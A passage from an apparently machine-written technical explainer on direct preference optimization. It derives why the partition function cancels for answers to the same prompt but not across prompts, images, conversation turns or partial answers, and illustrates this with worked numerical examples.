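# When implicit rewards in direct preference optimization can be compared across prompts, segments and lengths

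## Direct preference optimization and the constant that cancels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people like, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, it did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from PPO, the established algorithm. DPO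 spread quickly, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant of it.

The shortcut depends on canceling a constant in each answer's reward that would take far too much computation to calculate. The two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they have the same constant, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. Researchers have since applied the same loss and its scores to comparisons in which the two sides differ in prompt, image, conversation history or length. Whether the constant still cancels in those cases depends on the steps of the derivation.

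### Answers, pairs and preferences

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole answer y, made of T tokens, as the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

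An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In a minimal example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the DPO tool in the open-source library TRL, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". People can label the responses, but according to Lambert, most popular datasets now rely on a strong model's ratings. Some developers skip the rating. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, they took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model about a fiftieth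 of that size.

To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. Each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on the two rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad r_1=r(x,y_1),\quad r_2=r(x,y_2)$$

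The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that it is preferred is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves every preference probability for that prompt unchanged. Such an addition is a prompt-only shift, and comparing answers to the same prompt cannot reveal it.

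### The best policy under a penalty for drift

RLHF and DPO share a goal: earn as much reward as possible without straying far from a frozen starting model, the reference model. For a single prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from the policy, and it equals zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The coefficient beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift, so a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model.

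This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO. Write the KL divergence out as an average, then divide everything by −beta, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). The denominator then becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values need not add up to 1. Their sum is the partition function:

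$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing by Z(x) repairs the distribution, and subtracting log Z(x) outside keeps the equation balanced:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]-\log Z(x)$$

The average is now itself a KL divergence, between the policy and the repaired distribution. Its lowest possible value is zero, and it reaches zero only when the two coincide. The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy at all, so it has no say in which policy wins. The optimum is therefore

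$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. At this optimum the objective equals beta times log Z(x), so this constant is the highest penalized return possible for the prompt.

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every answer the model could write, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. To get around this, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

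### Reading the formula backwards

Take the logarithm of both sides of the optimum and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term in brackets is the log-ratio, which is the log of the policy's probability for the answer minus the log of the reference model's. Beta times the log-ratio is the implicit reward, so the true reward is the implicit reward plus a constant that depends on the prompt but not on the answer.

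Now subtract the reward of a rejected response y_l from that of a chosen response y_w to the same prompt:

$$\begin{aligned}
r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)&=\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\Big]-\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\Big]\\
&=\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}
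\end{aligned}$$

Since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference, it never needs Z(x).

Small invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that "The sky is" has just three possible continuations and that beta equals 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.4 | 1.39 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
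| grey | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| green | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

The fourth column adds up to 2, so Z(x) is 2, and every implicit reward is log 2, or 0.69, lower than the true reward. The gap between "blue" and "green" is 2.08 on either scale, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a preference for "blue" eight times out of nine in both cases. But "grey" has a true reward of zero and an implicit reward of −0.69, and a reader who sees only the implicit reward can't tell how much of it comes from the answer and how much from the prompt.

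### The loss and its gradient

DPO puts the trainable policy, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum and adjusts it until the observed labels become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where r̂_θ is the implicit reward under the current policy. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. Everything in it is cheap to compute: four log-probabilities, two from each model. As *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, the loss also does not respond to changes in Z(x), so it gives the model no incentive to keep a good estimate of it.

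Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by a weight, which is the sigmoid of the difference between the two implicit rewards, rejected minus chosen. When training starts from the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. The weight rises toward 1 for pairs in which the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and falls toward 0 for pairs in which the chosen response leads by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight can make the model's output degenerate.

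During training, TRL logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, the average for the rejected responses, and the margin between the two. The constant beta log Z(x) cancels only in the margin. The chosen average covers many prompts, and each implicit reward in it omits that prompt's beta log Z(x). If this average rises, the policy has moved toward the chosen responses relative to the reference model, but this does not show that they have a higher reward than another set of responses to other prompts.

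### Rankings of more than two answers

Nothing in the cancellation is special to pairs. When a judge ranks K answers to one prompt, the Plackett–Luce model describes the ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. If τ(k) denotes the answer in place k, then

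$$p(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_{\tau(k)})\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(r(x,y_{\tau(j)})\big)}$$

With two answers, this ranking model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When each r is written as the implicit reward plus beta log Z(x), every exponential in the numerators and denominators contains the factor Z(x) to the power beta, which cancels from each fraction. In the sky example, the ranking blue, grey, green therefore has a probability of 0.48 under both the true and the implicit rewards. The cancellation works for any number of answers, provided that they all respond to the same prompt. Lambert notes that practitioners use the ranking version far less than the one for pairs.

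### What the derivation assumes

The route from the objective to the loss uses five assumptions.

- Both answers respond to the same context, meaning everything the model conditions on before it answers: prompt, system message, image and earlier turns.
- Both log-ratios use the same reference model. Z(x) is a sum over that model's probabilities, so two reference models would bring in two constants.
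- Both use the same beta, which appears inside Z(x) as well as in front of its logarithm.
- The log-probabilities cover whole answers, because the sum in Z(x) runs over whole answers.
- Judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, or Plackett–Luce for rankings.

Whether implicit rewards can be compared across prompts, segments and lengths depends on whether the answers share the same context, are scored whole and have the same beta. A different image or conversation history changes the context. A loss on selected tokens scores only part of the answer. Software can also do this unintentionally. By default, TRL cuts sequences off after 1,024 tokens, so a long response enters the loss without its ending. Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, which in effect makes beta depend on the answer's length.

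The requirement that both answers share a reference model is easier to meet. TRL has an option that blends the current policy into the reference model every 512 steps, but even then, training scores both answers in a pair against the same reference model at each step.

The Bradley–Terry model can fail within a single prompt. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of rewards fits their preferences, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures this kind of failure with a quantity called triangle-curl and separates it from errors that arise because the class of available scores is too narrow. Z(x) still cancels in such cases, but no reward of the assumed kind produced the labels.

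Recent work has identified two further unstated conditions in the derivation. One is that the formula for the optimum assumes the policy can represent any distribution over answers, which no real network can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. If most of the data compare A with C, DPO raises the probability of A to fit those comparisons and ends up favoring A over the better answer B, with a lower average reward than the reference model had. Z(x) cancels exactly in this example because there is only one prompt, so a poor result from DPO is not in itself evidence that the missing constant caused it.

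The other condition concerns the quality of the reference model. Suppose it gives the rejected response a hundred times the probability of the chosen one, and the reward difference divided by beta is 2. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response by e², about 7.4, so the rejected response is still more than 13 times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only when the reference model is good enough to rule this out. That seems too strong, because the step from rewards to log-ratios is valid for any reference model that gives every response some probability, and Yang and colleagues themselves grant that the RLHF optimum would also prefer the rejected response here. They do show that a policy can reach the optimum and still prefer the rejected response.

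### One caption, two photographs

It takes very little to leave the shared context behind. A picture editor has the caption "A brown dog asleep on a red sofa" and two photographs, and wants to know which of them it fits better. For a model that reads images, the context now includes the photograph, m₁ or m₂, along with the instruction x. The answer y is the same on both sides, and the reward difference is

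$$\begin{aligned}
r(m_1,x,y)-r(m_2,x,y)={}&\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m_1,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m_1,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m_2,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m_2,x)}\\
&+\beta\log Z(m_1,x)-\beta\log Z(m_2,x)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the residual term. Z(m₁, x) sums over every caption the model might write for one photograph, weighting each by how well it suits that photograph, and Z(m₂, x) does the same for the other. Nothing in the derivation makes the two sums equal.

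Developers have trained models on comparisons of this form. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) paired one answer with an original image and with a cropped copy, and scored the pair with a DPO-style loss that contains the two log-ratios but no partition functions. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) objected that the two constants cannot cancel when the images differ. They proposed comparing two answers under each image instead, which keeps every subtraction within one context.

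## What remains when two answers come from different prompts

Two photographs bring two partition functions into a comparison, and so do two text prompts. Suppose a judge reads answer y₁ to prompt x₁ next to answer y₂ to prompt x₂ and picks the one with more merit. If the Bradley–Terry model covers such choices too, with a single reward scale for all prompts, the preference depends on r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂). Writing each reward as the optimal policy's implicit reward r̂ plus beta log Z gives

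$$p\big((x_1,y_1)\succ(x_2,y_2)\big)=\sigma\!\left(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)+\beta\log\frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}\right)$$

The last term, called the residual term, is zero when x₁ and x₂ are the same prompt. The ordinary DPO loss omits it even when the prompts differ, so its odds are wrong by a factor of (Z(x₁)/Z(x₂))^β. If β is 1 and Z(x₁) is three times Z(x₂), the true odds in favor of y₁ are three times the odds in the loss.

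Comparing answers to different prompts can be legitimate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within one prompt. Their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, analyzes separate reward models, in which a network scores each combination of prompt and answer. Training adjusts the scores until their differences predict the labels, which doesn't require the answers to share a prompt. The difficulty arises in DPO because a log-ratio replaces the score.

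### Two prompts in numbers

Let prompt A ask for a birthday toast and prompt B for advice on a minor burn. The reference model has two possible answers to each and gives them equal probability. The toast is either charming, with a reward of 2, or dull, with a reward of 0. The advice is either sound, with a reward of 1, or dangerous, with a reward of −3. With a beta of 1,

$$Z(A)=\tfrac12\left(e^{2}+e^{0}\right)=4.195,\qquad Z(B)=\tfrac12\left(e^{1}+e^{-3}\right)=1.384$$

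so beta log Z is 1.434 for the toast prompt and 0.325 for the burn prompt.

| Answer | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: charming toast | 2 | 0.88 | 0.566 |
| A: dull toast | 0 | 0.12 | −1.434 |
| B: sound advice | 1 | 0.98 | 0.675 |
| B: dangerous advice | −3 | 0.02 | −3.325 |

The charming toast has the higher true reward, but the sound advice has the higher implicit reward. A judge who follows the true rewards prefers the toast with probability σ(1), or 0.73. Without the residual term, the formula gives σ(0.566 − 0.675), or 0.47. The residual term is 1.434 − 0.325 = 1.109. Adding it to the implicit reward difference of −0.109 gives the true gap of 1, and leaving it out reverses the order because it is larger than that gap.

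The flip occurs at every beta. All the reference probabilities are equal, so the answer with the larger optimal probability has the larger implicit reward. Sound advice has the larger optimal probability at any beta because its alternative is so bad. As beta grows, the implicit rewards of the two best answers approach 1 and 2, a difference of one point in the wrong direction. As beta approaches zero, both rewards approach zero.

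### Rewards that same-prompt comparisons cannot tell apart

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Reward functions in the same equivalence class predict the same preferences between answers to one prompt. They also have the same optimal policy, because the shift multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels.

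Each class has infinitely many members, but only one has a partition function of 1 for every prompt. To find it, take any member and subtract beta log Z(x), which leaves the implicit reward. The check is short:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)=1$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent every class in this way, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. So DPO loses no generality when it compares answers to the same prompt. But it always picks the member of the class with Z = 1, and the true reward may be a different one.

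If we subtract 2 from both toast rewards, judges still prefer the charming toast to the dull one 88% of the time, and the optimal policy still produces it with probability 0.88. But sound advice now has a higher true reward than the charming toast, and the probability that a judge prefers the toast to the advice falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The policy and the reference model are the same in both cases, so the residual term can't be calculated from them alone. It requires other data, such as cross-prompt labels or the numerical ratings that some methods use to estimate Z.

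*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same freedom to flip the sign of a cross-prompt difference, and advises against directly comparing answers to different prompts. This is good advice for rewards learned from labels that compare answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues can recommend the opposite because their judges compare answers across prompts. Such labels link the reward scales of different prompts, and if they connect all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains unknown.

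Collecting more same-prompt labels does not remove the ambiguity, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The paper also identifies the prompt-only shift with potential-based shaping, a classic way to change rewards in reinforcement learning without changing the best policy. Giving every answer to some prompt the same bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change the paper's estimate of how strongly the reward depends on a feature such as answer length. The paper therefore supplies a centered version of the measure that ignores such bonuses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the general point that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device."

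Two rewards that differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt have the same optimal policy, but they can lead to different training runs. PPO learns an estimate of how much reward to expect from each prompt and subtracts it from the reward received. The shift changes how wrong the initial estimate is, and Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can then make different updates from the same batch of data. The shift doesn't change the updates of DPO or of their own algorithm, P3O, which uses only reward differences between two answers to one prompt. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57% of the time, but this result does not isolate the effect of the shifts because the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

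### Implicit reward as relative advantage

The subtracted quantity, beta log Z(x), is the highest penalized return possible for the prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call the prompt's value. In the notation used here, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, express the relation as

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

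An implicit reward is therefore an advantage, meaning the answer's reward minus the value of its prompt. The value is a kind of average that favors better answers, so it lies between the mean reward of the reference model's answers and the best reward available. It moves toward the mean when beta is large and toward the best when beta is small. For the toast prompt, the mean is 1, the best is 2 and the value is 1.434. For the burn prompt, the mean is −1, the best is 1 and the value is 0.325. The dangerous advice lowers the burn prompt's value, which raises the implicit reward of the sound advice.

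Probabilities can be read the same way. At the optimum, the charming toast is 1.76 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the sound advice is 1.96 times as likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* cautions that even within one prompt, a higher implicit reward means only that an answer's probability has risen more, or fallen less, relative to the reference model, and both answers may have become less likely. When the prompts differ, the answer with the higher implicit reward need not even have the higher true reward.

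An answer's implicit reward also cannot exceed beta times log(1/π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model's probability of giving that answer, because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model already gives the right capital of France 99% of the time, that answer's implicit reward is at most about 0.01 when beta is 1, however much judges like it. If the reference model usually gets a question wrong, even a modest increase in the right answer's probability can give that answer a much higher implicit reward.

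### When the omission does no harm

If two prompts have equal values, the residual term is zero and the ordinary formula is exact. Paraphrases of one question should have nearly equal values if the reference model answers them similarly and judges reward those answers similarly. Richemond and colleagues describe a similar condition for training on single answers, where one constant can replace the value function without loss if all prompts have the same value under the optimal policy.

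Equal average rewards are not enough, because the spread of the rewards also matters. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier RLHF work shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero for each prompt. In the example, this turns the toast rewards into 1 and −1 and the advice rewards into 2 and −2. The values become 0.434 and 1.325, which are still far apart.

The omission is also harmless if judges themselves subtract the value of the prompt. A judge comparing two answers might rate each one relative to the question it was given. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed a similar model, called the regret model, for choices between stretches of behavior, such as two routes through a grid. It assumes that people judge how far each route falls short of the best possible decisions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from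 Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, illustrate it with two routes that each lose two points. One is optimal, while the other is four points worse than optimal play. The routes tie on accumulated reward, but the regret model favors the optimal one, and Knox and colleagues suspect most readers would too.

A regret judge would be indifferent between the charming toast and the sound advice, since each is the best answer to its prompt. DPO's formula gives 0.47 instead of 0.50 because the value it uses is the penalized return, not the best reward. Across all four pairings of a toast with a piece of advice, the formula stays within 0.03 of the regret judge's preference probability, but it differs by as much as 0.26 from that of a judge who follows the true rewards.

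It is hard to tell from same-prompt comparisons which kind of judge labels real data. Knox and colleagues show that the two models of judgment coincide when both stretches of behavior start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions. They therefore argue that what developers took for a learned reward in the RLHF training of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models could equally be a learned advantage. Contrastive preference learning uses the same idea to train a policy directly from regret-based preferences over longer sequences.

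People seem able to judge by either accumulated reward or regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked participants to compare routes in a driving game. When they showed participants each route's accumulated reward or regret, or trained them to judge by one of these, the choices closely followed the intended preference model. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant for some models and settings but not others. In a follow-up experiment, participants learned to follow one of the models and then had to apply it in a new domain. For one model, their choices in the new domain showed no sign of following it, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

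These results suggest that a developer who collects cross-prompt labels could ask annotators to judge each answer by what its prompt permits, and then leave out the residual term. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from games with known scores. The study's formal setup also assumes that both routes start in the same place, so the study does not settle whether people correct for a better or worse start. The regret model further assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, this is probably less true where they have less expertise. For example, an annotator who does not know how good an answer about a rare disease could be cannot judge a given answer against that standard.

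### A margin that nobody chose

For judges who do follow the true rewards, leaving out the residual term has the same effect as building a margin into the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add such a margin on purpose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta_r\big)$$

The offset Δ_r grows with the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. For example, the gap in implicit reward should be larger between a harmless answer and a toxic one than between a smooth answer and a slightly clumsy one. A classifier or human ratings can supply the quality difference, and a coefficient α sets how strongly it affects the offset. When α is zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

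If we add independent Gumbel noise to each implicit reward, the probability that the chosen response has a higher noisy reward than the rejected one is the Bradley–Terry probability. The probability that its noisy reward is higher by more than Δ_r is the sigmoid in the loss above.

For a cross-prompt pair, let g be the current gap between the two implicit rewards, chosen minus rejected, and let δ be the residual term, beta log Z(x_w)/Z(x_l). The correct loss is −log σ(g + δ). The ordinary loss is −log σ(g), which equals −log σ((g + δ) − δ), so on the scale of true rewards it is DPO with an offset of δ. Reaching the same loss therefore takes a larger true-reward gap when the chosen response answers the higher-value prompt, and a smaller one when it answers the lower-value prompt. In the example, δ is 1.109 when the judge picks the toast and −1.109 when the judge picks the advice.

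Amini and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels before they add their offset. Their offset reflects what they know about the two answers. The accidental offset left when the answers come from different prompts depends only on those prompts, so it can be large when the answers are equally good and zero when one is excellent and the other terrible.

Deliberate offsets change what a model learns. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with and without an offset, and compared how the runs traded off reward against drift from the reference model. Runs with an offset made up 100%, 66% and 100% of those with the best trade-offs at 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs, respectively. This shows that deliberate offsets can help and gives some reason to expect that arbitrary ones would do harm, though it does not measure that harm.

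DPO scales each gradient step by a weight, which is σ(−g) in the ordinary loss and σ(−g − δ) in the correct one. Suppose training starts from the reference model, so g is zero, and δ is 5 because the chosen response answers a much more rewarding prompt. The correct weight is 0.007, because the prompts alone explain the label and the pair provides almost no information about the answers. The ordinary weight is 0.5, about 75 times as large.

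Averaged over many judgments of the same pair, the strength and direction of the step depend on the true preference probability minus the predicted one. A positive number raises the log-probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second. For the charming toast against the sound advice, where the true probability is 0.731, this gives:

| Policy | Residual term | Predicted preference for the toast | Average push toward the toast |
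|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | included | 0.752 | −0.021 |
| Reference model | omitted | 0.500 | +0.231 |
| Optimal policy | included | 0.731 | 0.000 |
| Optimal policy | omitted | 0.473 | +0.258 |

At the start of training, leaving out the residual term reverses the direction of the average step and makes it about eleven times as large. At the optimum, the correct loss leaves the policy unchanged, but the ordinary loss moves it away from the optimum and makes the sound advice less likely, even though that advice is the best answer to its prompt.

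### Why the policy cannot add the constant itself

A separate reward model could learn the missing term by raising its score for every answer to prompt A by 1.109. A policy cannot do the same. Adding f(x) to every implicit reward for a prompt means multiplying every probability by exp(f(x)/β):

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}=e^{f(x)/\beta}$$

The new probabilities must also sum to 1, so f(x) must be zero. For the toast prompt, the shift would triple both probabilities, to a total of about 3.03. Rafailov and colleagues use this argument to prove that each class has only one reward function of DPO's form. Richemond and colleagues prove a matching result for training on numerical rewards. If the data cover every answer the reference model can give, only one combination of policy and value function fits the rewards exactly, so the policy cannot absorb part of the value.

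The conflict arises from the limits of what a policy can represent, as in the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues. A reward model for the example here assigns four scores, which have three independent differences because adding a constant to all four changes nothing. The policy has only two free probabilities, one per prompt, and same-prompt comparisons already determine both, so the cross-prompt gap has to be −0.109 whatever the cross-prompt labels are. Checking for cyclic preferences would not reveal this conflict, because the residual terms sum to zero around any loop of prompts.

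The policy can only move probability between answers to the same prompt. Suppose it trains on the cross-prompt comparison alone, with labels in the true proportions and one adjustable number per prompt that sets the odds between that prompt's two answers. Starting from the reference model, gradient descent in small steps stops when the charming toast has a probability of 0.67 and the sound advice 0.25. The policy then predicts the cross-prompt preference perfectly but gives dangerous advice three times out of four.

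Same-prompt data keep the policy closer to the optimum. If training gives equal weight to this comparison and the two same-prompt ones, the best compromise is 0.90 for the charming toast and 0.98 for the sound advice, close to the optimal 0.88 and 0.98. But the policy still doesn't account for the cross-prompt labels, because the predicted preference for the toast over the advice is 0.48.

The example has only two answers per prompt, which makes the constraint tighter than it is in practice. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and each long answer has a tiny probability. If two training answers each have a probability of one in a million, tripling both takes only four millionths from all the others. Training can therefore add the missing constant to the implicit rewards of the training answers, although not to those of every possible answer. The policy can then fit cross-prompt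 labels almost perfectly, so a low training loss does not show that the missing term was harmless.

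## Derivations for conversations, segments and selected tokens

Two answers to one prompt share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the model conditions each answer's tokens on a different text, and each text has its own partition function over possible next tokens. These partition functions don't appear in the original derivation of DPO, which treats a whole answer as one choice made at the prompt. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the loss token by token and shows that the partition functions at the intermediate texts cancel, provided that both answers run to their end and that each token fully determines the next text. The first condition fails when the loss scores only part of an answer, and the second fails when users or tools reply unpredictably.

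### One identity for every token

In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state s_t and the next token is the action a_t. Appending the token to the text gives the next state. The state value V*(s) is the highest penalized return still obtainable from s, and it is zero once the answer has ended. The action value is the token's own reward plus the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

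Choosing one token is then the same problem as choosing one answer, with the action value in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives an identity for each token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

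Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref in their action value, so their version looks slightly different but is equivalent. Now add up the identity over an answer of T tokens. Every intermediate state value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_0)$$

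The left side is the implicit reward of the whole answer. The starting state s₀ is the prompt, so V*(s₀) is beta log Z(x), which cancels between two answers to the same prompt. The answers can have different lengths because each has only one such constant, rather than one per token. *2D-DPO* (2024) follows the same steps to justify a token-level form of the loss.

The identity also holds for whole turns of a conversation, as long as the user's replies are predictable. Suppose an assistant helping with a printer either asks for the model number or guesses it, and then proposes a fix. The right and wrong fixes have rewards of 2 and 0 after asking, and 1 and −3 after guessing. These are the rewards of the toast and burn prompts from the previous section, so with the same beta and even reference probabilities, the state values are again 1.434 after asking and 0.325 after guessing. The value at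 the start is log((4.195 + 1.384)/2), or 1.026.

| Conversation | True reward | Implicit reward, turn 1 | Implicit reward, turn 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, right fix | 2 | 0.408 | 0.566 | 0.974 |
| Ask, wrong fix | 0 | 0.408 | −1.434 | −1.026 |
| Guess, right fix | 1 | −0.701 | 0.675 | −0.026 |
| Guess, wrong fix | −3 | −0.701 | −3.325 | −4.026 |

Every sum is 1.026 below the true reward, so the differences between sums are all correct. Asking has no reward of its own, but its implicit reward is 0.408 because it raises the state value from 1.026 to 1.434. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a form of credit assignment, in which the model uses labels on complete answers to learn which steps made a good outcome more likely.

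However, the log-ratios don't show where the reward itself arose. If asking earned 1 point and each later fix earned 1 point less, the conversation totals and all the log-ratios would stay the same. In general, adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The ambiguity that a prompt-only shift creates at the prompt therefore exists at every token.

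### Scoring only part of an answer

If the loss covers only the tokens from position i up to, but not including, position j, the sum stops telescoping at the edges:

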